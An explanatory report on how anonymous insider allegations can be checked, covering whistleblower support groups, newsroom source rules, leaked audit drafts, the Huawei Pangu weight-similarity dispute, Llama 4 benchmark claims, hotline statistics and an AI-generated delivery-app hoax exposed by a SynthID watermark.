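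Psst's best-known case also provides little evidence about matching. Psst represented a group of former Microsoft employees who objected to the company selling AI to oil companies while promoting AI as a way to cut emissions. Psst already represented the group when it opened the safe, so the safe did not bring them together. Acting together did have an advantage, because Gibson told TIME that Microsoft could not immediately tell who in the group had supplied the information, though one member, Holly Alpine, is publicly known. Psst lists other cases that led to articles in The New Yorker and ProPublica, about a wedding company and militias. None of these cases concerns the safety testing of a frontier model.

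Matching needs many users. The table gives an illustrative calculation of the chance that at least two people make a deposit, assuming that each decides independently and that their tags match.

| People who know about the problem | Each has a 10% chance of depositing | Each has a 50% chance of depositing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 50% |
| 5 | 8% | 81% |
| 20 | 61% | Over 99% |

If few insiders have heard of Psst, matching might work at a large laboratory where 20 people know about a skipped test, but it will rarely help at a startup where only three people know. Gibson told GIJN that Psst needed to make more people aware of the feature.

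Support groups can still help someone who never finds a match. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that The Signals Network provides legal support, housing and mental health care. Psst also helps with media training, physical security and digital security, and can advise people who are already talking to a reporter.

Some insiders first ask a chatbot for advice. In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* (Halgand-Mishra), the director of The Signals Network reports that ChatGPT had recommended the group to several whistleblowers, and worries about how much they told the chatbot. A court can order a company to hand over chat logs, and legal privilege may not cover them. Insiders at an AI company have a further reason for caution, since their employer may run the chatbot.

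### How newsrooms handle a confidential source

A reporter and a source should first agree on what the reporter may do with the information. In the Post's memo, "on background" means that the paper may quote the source but not name them, and "off the record" means that it may not use the information at all, even for further reporting. The memo warns that many people say "off the record" when they only want to keep their name out of the paper. Older BBC guidance, available from Discover Leveson, suggests asking whether the person wants to be anonymous to the general public or to people who know them well. Insiders usually need the second kind, which is harder to provide because colleagues may recognise a phrase or a detail that only a few people knew.

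The reporter then establishes who the source is and how they know what they claim. This can expose an impostor, as it did when the newsletter Platformer vetted a false source. According to the Online News Association, reporters can research a source's credentials but, having promised confidentiality, generally cannot ask other people whether the source is credible.

A source who confides in one journalist will usually become known to someone else in the newsroom. At the Post, at least one editor must know the source of anything the paper prints, and the paper cannot publish information from a source who refuses this. Poynter (2016) reported a similar rule at The New York Times. According to iMediaEthics' *Leaked memo from NY Times reminds staff of anonymous source policy*, the memo's author occasionally spot-checked whether editors did know. Reuters' *Standards & Values* treats a promise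 of confidentiality as the agency's, so a reporter may have to name the source to a supervisor. RTDNA advises reporters to explain such rules to the source.

Next the reporter looks for corroboration. AP routinely requires more than one independent source for anonymous material. The Post prefers at least two, ideally with first-hand knowledge, and sometimes accepts a document as the second. Reuters relies on a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases and with special authorisation. Two colleagues who heard the same rumour are not independent sources, and a document from the original source adds little until the reporter has checked it separately. A match at Psst could provide an independent second source if both people saw the problem first-hand.

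The Post tells reporters to give the company a reasonable time to comment and to avoid calling just before the deadline. The company may be able to correct a mistake or supply missing context, but it also learns that someone has talked. If only four people received a document, quoting it in the question could expose the source before the story appears.

Finally, the newsroom decides how to describe the source. The Post wants a more specific description than "informed sources", and AP wants reporters to explain the source's motive when it is relevant. Under the New York Times memo, reporters should explain why the source needs anonymity, for example because a company threatens to fire people who talk to the press. The Post does not let reporters protect a source with a false statement, such as writing that the person refused to talk. It also refuses to print personal attacks by unnamed people,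 so it would probably have rejected parts of the unsigned 2023 letter about Sam Altman.

### Refusals, and why some people publish first

An intermediary can turn an insider away. A newsroom may decline a story about a ten-person startup because its readers have never heard of the company, or because proving the claim would take too long. AP allows anonymous material only if it is information, not opinion or speculation. That excludes an insider who is mainly concerned that managers are reckless and has no specific incident to report. Such a person may do better to speak openly, as Jacob Coxon did.

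Support groups have limits too. Psst gives priority to people in technology and American government, and tries to refer ordinary workplace disputes elsewhere. It had five employees in August 2025, according to Jones. Halgand-Mishra reports that the number of people who contacted The Signals Network rose by 268% in 2025, while the number it supported almost doubled. The share it supported therefore fell by nearly half. Some of the additional people who contacted it may not have needed its help, but the figures suggest that insiders cannot count on getting it.

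Self-publication avoids the risk that a newsroom will turn the story down. Reporters who would have ignored an email about an unknown startup may take an interest once customers are discussing the evidence, and several can examine it at the same time. The author can see who gets in touch before deciding whether to trust anyone with their name. DeepDelver did this, publishing the evidence about Delve along with a way for reporters to get in touch.

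But an author who publishes first cannot take back customers' private data, and the company learns of the accusation before any reporter has questioned it. A lawyer can reduce these risks by reviewing the material in advance, without insisting that the insider go to a newspaper. For people who want to tell their own story, Psst also offers to publish a first-person account on its own channels alongside a reported article in a traditional news outlet.

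## Can readers test a claim without knowing its author?

An editor who prints an insider's allegation has usually spoken to that person. Readers of the Delve posts had only the text and the files, but they could still ask three separate things:

- whether a document is genuine
- whether it shows what the author says it shows
- whether the author is who they claim to be

Whether a source is genuine and whether a claim is true are separate questions, since an impostor can pass on a real file and an honest employee can misread one. For example, Delve itself confirmed that the spreadsheet was real without needing DeepDelver's name, and anyone with the drafts could then examine what they showed about the audits without needing it either.

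The author's identity matters most when a claim depends on the author's word. DeepDelver reported, for example, that Delve told a customer on a call that every compliance platform prepares drafts this way. DeepDelver heard this from the customer and published no recording, so readers have to trust two people they cannot identify.

### Ways to check

If an author explains the method and uses public data, other people can repeat the analysis. Anyone could have counted the controls on Delve's public trust pages without using a file from DeepDelver. But repeating the search for identical sentences in the leaked drafts would only confirm that DeepDelver counted correctly, not that the drafts are authentic.

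Comparing texts can help readers test a claim. A Delve customer can compare its own copy of a draft with the leaked one. DeepDelver also suggested downloading finished reports from customers' trust pages and comparing them with the drafts. Because the finished reports come from the customers, a match would be evidence both that the leaked drafts are real and that the auditors changed little.

The mail-server signature that the Harvard lab's prototype uses to confirm employment can also help show that a leaked email is genuine. Anyone who has the complete original message, including its normally hidden headers, can use the company's public key to check that the company's server signed the message and that the signed parts have not changed since. A screenshot or pasted text is not enough. DeepDelver published Kaushik's December email as text, so readers could not run this check. The customers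 who received the email could, if Delve's server signed it.

A valid signature shows which company's mail system handled a message, but not whether its contents are true or who wrote it. Companies periodically replace their keys, which can make old emails harder to check. The headers usually include the recipient's address, so an insider who publishes a complete email to prove it is real may identify themselves.

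Readers can also look for a second source who learned about the matter separately. Ten news articles about the same Substack post amount to one source. DeepDelver wrote that users at other Delve customers had compared notes and found the same patterns in all their accounts. Those people could be valuable witnesses, but the post does not identify them, so readers have only DeepDelver's word that they exist until they speak for themselves.

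A company's denial may confirm part of the allegation. Companies have little reason to admit something embarrassing that isn't true, so an admission is usually stronger evidence than the accuser's assertion. In April, Delve announced that it had halted automation that interacted with audit workflows, which implies that it had been using some. Silence is much weaker evidence, because lawyers often advise companies to say as little as possible.

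### What ordinary audit boilerplate would also predict

Repeated text is evidence of fraud only to the extent that it would be unusual in honest audits, and much of it would not be. DeepDelver itself explains that, in a SOC 2 report, the company usually bases its signed assertion on the auditor's template and often draws up its list of controls with help from a compliance platform. Auditors also use standard wording for their overall opinion when they find no serious problems. DeepDelver objected that every draft contained the same overall conclusion, but honest audits with good results could also have nearly identical conclusions.

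The table sets several of DeepDelver's findings against two explanations.

| Finding in the drafts | If honest auditors used templates | If someone wrote the results in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's overall opinion has the same wording | Expected | Expected |
| Customers' system descriptions share whole sentences | Quite likely, if customers accepted the suggested text | Expected |
| Descriptions of cloud hosting differ only in the provider's name | Possible, if the text is general enough | Expected |
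| Every three-month audit reports that the same four events never happened | Very unlikely | Expected |
| Test results appear before the customer has described its systems | Possible only if auditors replaced them later | Expected |

Only the last two rows help much in choosing between the explanations. DeepDelver wrote at length about findings that fit both, including programming error messages in the spreadsheet where company names should have been. Those messages are good evidence that a script produced the drafts. But a script can also fill in an honest template, so they do not show that anyone skipped the testing.

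The one customer that wrote its own detailed system description provides a better check, because it described many security measures that the other reports did not mention. If the auditor had designed tests for each company, this customer's report should have contained different ones, but DeepDelver found the same controls, tests and conclusions as in the others. The customer's description also stated that the audit covered availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy as well as security, but the report listed tests only for security. Anyone with the report can confirm this mismatch without knowing who DeepDelver is. However, this is only one report, and the auditor might have had a reason to keep to the standard list.

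### How much a second check adds

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows why it matters whether two checks are independent. The following numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real allegation.

If 30 of 100 anonymous allegations are true, a reader who knows nothing else should give each one a 30% chance of being true. If a certain kind of evidence turns up for half of the true allegations and a tenth of the false ones, it will turn up for 15 true allegations and 7 false ones. An allegation with this evidence therefore has a 15 in 22, or 68%, chance of being true.

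The same calculation is shorter with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

| Stage | Odds that the allegation is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 30 to 70, or 0.43 | 30% |
| After one check (multiply by 5) | 2.14 | 68% |
| After a second, independent check (multiply by 5 again) | 10.7 | 91% |
| After a second check that mostly repeats the first (multiply by 1.1 instead) | 2.36 | 70% |

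The last row covers the case where both checks use the same leak. If somebody has altered the files, searches for two different repeated sentences will both give misleading results. The second search may still rule out a counting mistake, so the table multiplies by 1.1 rather than 1. A customer's own copy of its report, or an auditor who remembers signing without testing, would add much more evidence.

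Knowing the author mainly changes how likely a reader thinks the claim is before checking it. Someone who suspects a competitor of writing the post might start at 10%, then reach 36% after one check supports the claim and 74% after a second, independent one does. Someone who knows that the author is a respected former auditor might start at 60%, then reach 88% and 97% after the same checks. Enough good evidence brings their estimates closer together, so the author's name matters less.

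The author's choice of evidence matters too. If DeepDelver had tried 20 comparisons and published only the most suspicious one, an innocent company would have been more likely to look guilty, so readers should multiply by less than 5. Authors can reduce this problem by publishing everything they tried, including results that did not support their claims.

### The claim that Huawei's Pangu came from Alibaba's Qwen

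On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a large language model whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone could download. According to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025), a study posted on GitHub on 4 July alleged that the 72-billion-parameter model closely resembled Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

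The study came from a group calling itself HonestAGI. Its paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, lists six names but no university or employer, so readers had little to go on in judging who was behind it. They did not need to know, because both companies had published their weights and the method is simple:

1. Take four tables of weights, called the query, key, value and output matrices, from each layer of the model. The model uses them to work out which earlier words matter to the next one.
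2. Calculate the standard deviation of each matrix, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread. A model with 48 layers would give four sequences of 48 values.
3. Rescale each sequence so that its average is 0 and its own standard deviation is 1. This removes differences of scale and leaves the pattern of rises and falls from layer to layer.
4. Calculate the correlation between the matching sequences of two models, stretching the shorter one if the models have different numbers of layers. A correlation of 1 means that the patterns match perfectly.

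The correlations between Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. In a comparison of 12 models, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on models whose ancestry is public. The patterns of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model, stayed almost identical after the chip company Nvidia trained it further. A Qwen model's patterns remained similar after Alibaba "upcycled" it, converting it into a mixture of experts, which contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each word. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had probably made Pangu by upcycling a Qwen model and training it further, although Huawei had reported training Pangu from scratch.

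Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this on 5 July. According to The Decoder, the lab said it had developed the model in-house and trained it from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend hardware, and had not continued training another company's model. The lab acknowledged that it had referred to other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

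That admission concerns code, but HonestAGI's allegation concerned weights. A developer can use another company's published code and still train a model from new random weights. Similar code might lead to a similar design and training method, though, which could explain some of the resemblance. Huawei could have provided better evidence by releasing copies of Pangu saved early in training, before its weights had settled into a pattern.

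The main technical criticism is that a correlation of 0.927 may be less unusual than HonestAGI believed. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) ran the same method on 27 pairs of models that different organisations had trained independently. At least five pairs scored above 0.927. DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Meta's LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.956, and a smaller Qwen model and a model from the French company Mistral scored 0.931. If unrelated models can score that high, the Pangu result alone cannot establish copying.

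This may not be a refutation. Chen and colleagues list no pair that includes Pangu, and they were promoting a rival method. Their scores for unrelated models were generally higher than HonestAGI's, so the two teams may have calculated or combined the correlations differently. Both teams agree that the method gives high scores to models that share an ancestor, but they dispute whether it gives low enough scores to models that don't.

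HonestAGI's method did better in a separate team's test. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, reported that it was 99.6% accurate on a benchmark for detecting related models. This can be consistent with the high scores that Chen and colleagues found. If fine-tuned copies nearly always score 0.99, for instance, a threshold of 0.97 would separate them from unrelated pairs at 0.95. Pangu's 0.927 would then fall on the unrelated side. But HonestAGI could reply that training on trillions of words would have moved Pangu further from its ancestor than ordinary fine-tuning does, and the benchmark's overall accuracy does not show how to interpret a score in such a case.

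HonestAGI's strongest reply was that Pangu had too many kinds of overlap with the other model for them all to be coincidental. In *LLM Fingerprint*, a copy of the notes that accompanied the analysis, the group conceded that one or two kinds could be coincidental, but said the models also resembled each other in their feed-forward networks (the parts of each layer that process each word separately) and in several smaller sets of parameters.

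One similarity in how the two models were built could produce several of these matches, because all these parameters belong to the same models and develop together during training. The matches are therefore less persuasive than independent ones, which would be very strong evidence. The match in the feed-forward networks adds some evidence, because Yoon and colleagues found substantial differences there between two models in the Qwen family, but it adds less than a second, unrelated test would.

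Zhang and Goldstein offer a different kind of test. Language models store a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word in their vocabulary. When two developers start from different random numbers, the position of each number in the list is arbitrary, so the seventeenth position in one model need not correspond to the seventeenth in the other. Zhang and Goldstein look for the best match between the two models' positions and calculate how likely a match that good would be by chance.

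Zhang and Goldstein tested whether similar training could produce a false match under their method for detecting possible copying. They trained four small models from two random starting points and two sets of text. Models with the same starting point matched even when the text differed. Models with different starting points showed no significant match in their vocabularies, even after training on the same text. The method therefore comes closer to testing for copied weights than a comparison of general patterns does. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu among 25 further models they examined and described it as a model of "unclear origin". They caution that their method can supply evidence of possible copying but is not meant for making direct accusations.

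Comparing what two models write is even riskier. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a trial of an earlier test based on the similarity of models' outputs. Two separately trained Pythia models had a similarity of 0.798, higher than the 0.771 between one of them and its own fine-tuned descendant. The test gave the unrelated pair a p-value of about 0.00001, which researchers would normally take as overwhelming evidence that the models were related. Such a p-value is reliable only if the test's assumptions about how similar unrelated models tend to be are correct.

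HonestAGI's paper also has flaws that a reader can spot without expertise. It gives Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in one place and 15 trillion in another. Three references, to papers from three different months, have catalogue numbers that end in consecutive figures, so they look more like placeholders than real citations. These mistakes are a reason to repeat the calculations before relying on them, but they do not change the correlation between two sets of published weights.

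The accusations about people are much harder to support. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei may have fabricated parts of its technical report and that the model's main contributors probably knew of misconduct. Even proof that Pangu was derived from Qwen would not show which employees knew about it.

HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although copies survived. A self-described member of the Pangu team then posted a written account there under a whistleblower's pseudonym. According to dworks in *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*, the writer alleged that another team at Huawei had renamed Qwen and DeepSeek models and presented them as original work.

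If the author worked on Pangu and saw what the account describes, the account would be valuable independent evidence. But it appeared after HonestAGI published its allegation, so an impostor could have built a story around that allegation. Details that were not yet public and that somebody later confirmed would help readers tell an insider from an impostor. Readers can test the claim about renamed models on any weights Huawei has released, but they cannot use weights to find out who gave the orders.

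### The claim that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on a Saturday in April 2025. An allegation appeared almost at once on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum for people in North America. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reports that the unverified post spread to English-speaking readers through Reddit, and that its author appeared to claim to be a researcher in Meta's generative AI organisation.

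Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model that has already seen the questions and answers may score well without being any more capable. The author alleged that Llama 4 had done badly on benchmarks internally, and that company leaders had then suggested mixing benchmark questions into post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, to get a presentable result.

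Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* includes a translation of more of the post. The author wrote that Meta might stop investing if the team missed a deadline at the end of April. The author also claimed to have submitted a resignation and asked Meta to leave their name out of the Llama 4 technical report. They said they had heard that a Meta vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason, but this rumour adds nothing to the first-hand part of the account.

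Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, denied on X that Meta had trained on test sets and said it would never do so, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta blamed bugs for the mixed quality that early users had noticed.

The post and the denial address slightly different claims. In the translated passages, the author alleges that leaders suggested using test questions, whereas Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on them. Both statements could be true if someone made the suggestion and the team rejected it. As the story spread, people increasingly discussed it as an allegation that Meta had used the questions, which is more serious.

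Outsiders could partly test the more serious version because Meta had released the weights. They could compare the model's scores on well-known questions with its scores on new questions of the same difficulty, or reword the old ones. A large drop would suggest that the model had memorised answers. It would not show that anyone cheated, since benchmark questions circulate online and can enter a model's training data by accident. Testing the weights also could not reveal what a manager had suggested in a meeting.

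Meanwhile, readers had found a different problem with Meta's results. Maverick had come second on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Meta had entered a version optimised for conversation, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", rather than the model that people could download. heise online notes that the site allowed customised models and that Meta had labelled this one correctly, but that there was no notice that the result did not apply to the public version. A report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database quotes Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, as saying that the ranking had impressed him and that he regretted "not reading the small print".

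This discovery was a reason to look harder at Meta's other scores. It did not confirm the forum post, since submitting a special version to LMArena, where users vote on responses, is different from training on a benchmark's test answers. The post's author also does not seem to have supplied the evidence for the discovery, since anyone could compare the label on LMArena with the name of the model Meta had released.

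Meta never released Behemoth, the largest model in the family. In *Llama 4*, Lockwood attributes this to poor performance, although Meta had claimed that Behemoth outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This fits the forum author's description of a struggling project. But anyone who had tried the released models and found them disappointing could have guessed that the project was struggling, so the match is weak evidence that the author worked at Meta and even weaker evidence about the test questions.

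Readers could test the Pangu allegation without knowing who had made it, because HonestAGI's claim was about two public files. Researchers were still testing HonestAGI's method a year later. The central claim in the Llama 4 forum post was about a private conversation, so to check it, someone would have had to find the author, another person who was present, or an internal record.

### How companies judge anonymous reports

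Experiments suggest that professionals trust an allegation less when it is anonymous. Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, gave reports of financial misconduct to chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments, and their deputies. The reports differed in whether they were anonymous and in whether the wrongdoer had allegedly exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, which would reflect badly on the audit department, or had got around the controls.

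The executives considered anonymous reports significantly less credible. They also gave less credence to allegations that implied a failure by their own department, but assigned more resources to investigating those allegations. So people can doubt a report and still take it seriously. The finding also suggests that an accused company's first opinion of an allegation may partly reflect how much it would embarrass the people reading it.

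Another well-known experiment, on audit committee directors, should no longer count as evidence. It seemed to show that anonymous whistleblowers were less effective than known ones, and its publisher promoted it in 2010. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), the journal withdrew it because nobody could confirm the data that co-author James Hunton had supplied. Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. His co-author Jacob Rose, who also worked on the 2012 experiment, had asked for the retraction.

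The retracted study came from a named professor and was published in an academic journal. Knowing who was responsible helped the university investigate, but it did not make up for data that nobody else could check.

Company hotline records show how often investigators substantiate anonymous and named reports. The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) from NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for employers, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators substantiated, in whole or in part, 34% of anonymous reports, 50% of named ones and 44% overall. These rates have barely changed since 2023.

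Investigators confirm anonymous reports less often than named ones, but they still confirm about a third. The gap does not necessarily mean that anonymous reporters lie more often, because investigators can ask a named colleague for dates, witnesses and documents. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up, although that was the highest share in five years.

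The subject of the report may explain part of the gap as well. NAVEX gives these figures for all reports of each type in 2025:

| Subject | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 29% | 46% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |
| Human rights | 54% | 38% |

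People usually give their names when they report a data breach or an immediate danger, and investigators can often confirm these reports quickly. Complaints about how colleagues treat one another are more often anonymous and can rest on two conflicting accounts. The very low figure for retaliation doesn't fit this pattern, but comparing all named reports with all anonymous ones still partly compares different kinds of complaint.

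NAVEX also leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports may well be more common among those cases, because nobody could answer the investigators' questions. If so, fewer than 34% of anonymous reports lead to a confirmed finding. An unconfirmed allegation may still be true, because the company itself decides what counts as substantiated and may be reluctant to confirm a complaint about its senior managers.

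Neither the experiment nor NAVEX's figures measure how often anonymous public posts are true. The audit executives were judging reports made to a company, and NAVEX counts complaints that investigators could check against payroll records, emails and interviews. Most of those complaints don't involve fraud by the company's founders. People who publish on Substack or GitHub choose their own evidence, often after months of work, and outsiders can rarely see the internal records that would settle the matter. Using 34% as the starting probability for DeepDelver's allegations would treat a long, documented accusation against a company like a typical staff hotline complaint.

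## Can fabricated evidence be told from real evidence?

Documents made DeepDelver's accusation stronger than a typical hotline complaint, but documents can be forged. In January 2026, a hoaxer sent reporters a fake employee badge and a fake 18-page internal report to support a story that millions of people had already seen.

### The delivery-app hoax

On 2 January 2026 a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession about an unnamed food delivery company. The author claimed to be a developer who was leaving the company, and to be writing on a throwaway laptop in a public library. The main allegations, as Pringle (2026), in *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim*, and Restaurant Business' *A dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes a nerve* describe them, were:

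- The app gave drivers a hidden "desperation score". Drivers who accepted badly paid orders without hesitation scored high, and the app then hid better-paid orders from them.
- The company delayed ordinary orders by five to ten minutes so that priority delivery would seem faster.
- It charged a "regulatory response fee" and spent the money on lobbying against couriers' unions.
- It lowered drivers' base pay when customers tipped more.

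The post received over 87,000 upvotes and about 5,000 comments, and a copy on X drew more than 36 million views, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026). Tony Xu, DoorDash's chief executive, denied that the post described his company. Andrew Macdonald, an Uber executive, said it was not about Uber Eats and that he suspected it was made up. Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had meanwhile given the allegations credibility.

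Casey Newton, the founder of Platformer, saw the post that weekend and sent its author his contact details on Signal. Newton writes in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* that the author messaged him nine minutes later. The author complained that other news organisations wanted too much personal information, and offered a photograph of what appeared to be an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred.

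The next morning the author sent a report titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling", supposedly by a behavioural economics team at Uber. It was dated October 2024, was marked "Confidential" on every page, and had many charts and formulas. Newton admits that it fooled him at first. It looked like real AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

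Most of the report described the software behind the desperation score, but it also supported the post's other allegations, even those with no obvious connection to the score. It included a long section on evading regulators and proposed using drivers' Apple Watches and phone microphones to detect distress. The author told Newton that other reporters had the document too, and asked when Newton would publish. When Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help him understand it, the author replied, "Not really".

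Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which can check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images from its AI tools. The result was that "most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI". Newton told the author that he could not continue without a name and a LinkedIn profile. The author wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

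Other people found further problems. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company told Newton that such companies describe their experiments in narrowly focused documents and do not put sinister plans in writing. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) noted that the badge read "Uber Eats" rather than "Uber". The Verge's *That viral Reddit post about food delivery apps was an AI scam* (2026) reported that the post's author had also sent an internal document to Alex Shultz of the newsletter Hard Reset, and disappeared after Shultz questioned it.

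Several of these warning signs could also have come from a frightened but genuine insider.

| Warning sign | Could a genuine insider have produced it? |
|---|---|
| The author would not give a name or suggest a colleague | Easily, out of fear |
| The post was in good English, but the messages had many mistakes | Yes, if the author had used AI to polish the post |
| The badge carried Google's watermark | Possibly, if the author had used a Google AI tool to hide the name |
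| The badge had the wrong company name | Unlikely |
| One technical report supported every allegation in the post | Very unlikely |
| The author left when asked for a name | Yes, though a genuine insider might have offered other proof |

The watermark was the clearest technical finding, but it applied only to the badge. The case against the report was based on its contents, which someone who knew the industry could judge better than Newton could.

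Restaurant Business reports that Harry Campbell, who founded a website about ride-hailing, called the claim about priority delivery verifiably false. He explained that customers who pay the fee get their food first when a driver carries several orders. But a company could do that and still delay everyone else's order, so his explanation alone would not have disproved the allegation, which was in fact invented.

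### Why people believed it

Delivery companies had already faced similar accusations, some backed by good evidence. In February 2025 DoorDash agreed to pay $16.75 million to settle an investigation by New York's attorney general, Courthouse News reported. The attorney general found that DoorDash had used customers' tips to cover pay it had already guaranteed to drivers. Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash to Pay $16.8 Million in Back Pay to New York Couriers* (2025) gives an example: if DoorDash had guaranteed $10 for an order and the customer tipped $3, the company paid only $7, so the driver still received $10 in total.

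DoorDash used this pay model from May 2017 to September 2019. The company told Restaurant Dive that it had not used the model since 2019 and believed it had properly represented how it paid drivers. The hoaxer's claim about tips resembled what DoorDash had done years earlier. The fake report also alluded to Greyball, a tool Uber once used to hide from regulators. Los Deliveristas Unidos, which represents delivery workers in New York, told Restaurant Business that the claims "fit a pattern delivery workers know all too well".

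This history was a good reason to investigate the post but did not corroborate it. A hoaxer can read about old scandals as easily as an insider can, and will probably choose allegations that people already find believable. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* similarly argues that the industry's reputation was a reason for more scepticism, and that believing false stories undermines the documented ones.

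### What is cheap to fake, and what is not

Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found such a document highly credible, because few people would have spent that much time deceiving a reporter. AI can now produce the report in minutes and the badge in seconds.

Forgery is much older than AI. Newton recalls that in 2004 the American television programme *60 Minutes* used forged documents in a story about George W. Bush's service in the Air National Guard. AI has mainly made forgery easier, so a detailed document should now be less persuasive. If, for illustration, 20 in 100 true allegations come with a long technical report but only 1 in 100 false ones do, such a report multiplies the odds that an allegation is true by 20. If AI raises the figure for false allegations to 10 in 100, the same report only doubles the odds. If false allegations came with such reports more often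 than true ones, perhaps because genuine insiders were afraid to copy anything, a report would count against the allegation.

Some kinds of evidence are still hard to fake, although each has a weakness:

| Evidence | Why it is hard to fake | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Records that outsiders can look up, such as company registers | The author does not control them | A hoaxer can build a false story around real records |
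| An email with a valid mail-server signature | A forger would need the company's secret key | A genuine email can contain false statements |
| Live access to a company system | The reporter can ask for a search that the author has not prepared for | AI can help build an imitation, and the company's logs may identify a genuine insider |
| Agreement with facts the author could not have known | A forger would have to guess them | The author may have learned them from someone else |

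Live access is most convincing when the reporter chooses what to look up and can check the answer elsewhere. A source who shares a screen and opens only pages they chose could be showing a mock-up.

Agreement with outside facts is better evidence of authenticity than agreement among the author's own documents. The fake Uber report matched the Reddit post closely because the same person was behind both. The Delve drafts would have been harder to fake because a forger would have had to reproduce private details of hundreds of companies, and most of those companies could have exposed a mistake.

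Genuine files do not prove that everything released with them is genuine. Newton notes that Russian military intelligence mixed real and forged emails in a 2017 leak about Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, which made the forgeries more believable. Even if every Delve customer confirmed its draft report, that would not authenticate the workplace messages DeepDelver published later.

### What a watermark can show

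Google's image watermark uses two neural networks. An encoder makes changes to a finished image that people cannot see, and a decoder later looks for those changes. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames this way.

Google DeepMind has published error rates for SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. The team added the watermark to 10,000 photographs and then altered them in 30 ways, including changes to colour, shape and image quality. They set the decoder so that it would wrongly find a watermark in about 0.1% of unmarked images. It found the watermark in 99.98% of marked images after alterations of random strength, and in 99.72% after the most severe ones. The corresponding rates for the best competing method were 90.62% and 83.37%.

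These results suggest that cropping or compressing an image will seldom remove the watermark, but they do not show how often a skilled attacker could. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive. They also discuss forgery, in which someone adds the watermark to an image that should not have it. In principle, a company or its supporters could add a forged watermark to a genuine photograph to discredit it.

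A positive result also doesn't prove that a leaked photograph is fake, because Gemini's message to Newton covered images that Google's AI had edited as well as those it had generated. A photo of a real badge might produce a positive result if an insider had used such a tool to remove a name from it. Before calling an image fake, a reporter should ask how the source edited it and whether the original still exists.

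Failing to find Google's watermark does not prove that an image is real, because many image generators do not add it. The hoaxer could have avoided detection by using one of them. Some companies instead attach a signed record of an image's origin as metadata, under the C2PA standard. Gowal and colleagues point out that people often strip metadata by accident and can easily do so on purpose. A careful insider may also remove it from a genuine file to avoid being identified.

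A watermark check is also different from asking a chatbot whether a picture looks fake. The Verge first cited Gemini's comments on the badge's content as evidence that AI had generated it, but later corrected the story to say that the evidence was the watermark.

### What text detectors measure

No comparable watermark showed who had written the Reddit post, so The Verge ran its 586 words through several AI detectors and chatbots. Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude classified it as likely AI-generated. ZeroGPT and QuillBot classified it as human-written, and ChatGPT's answer was inconclusive.

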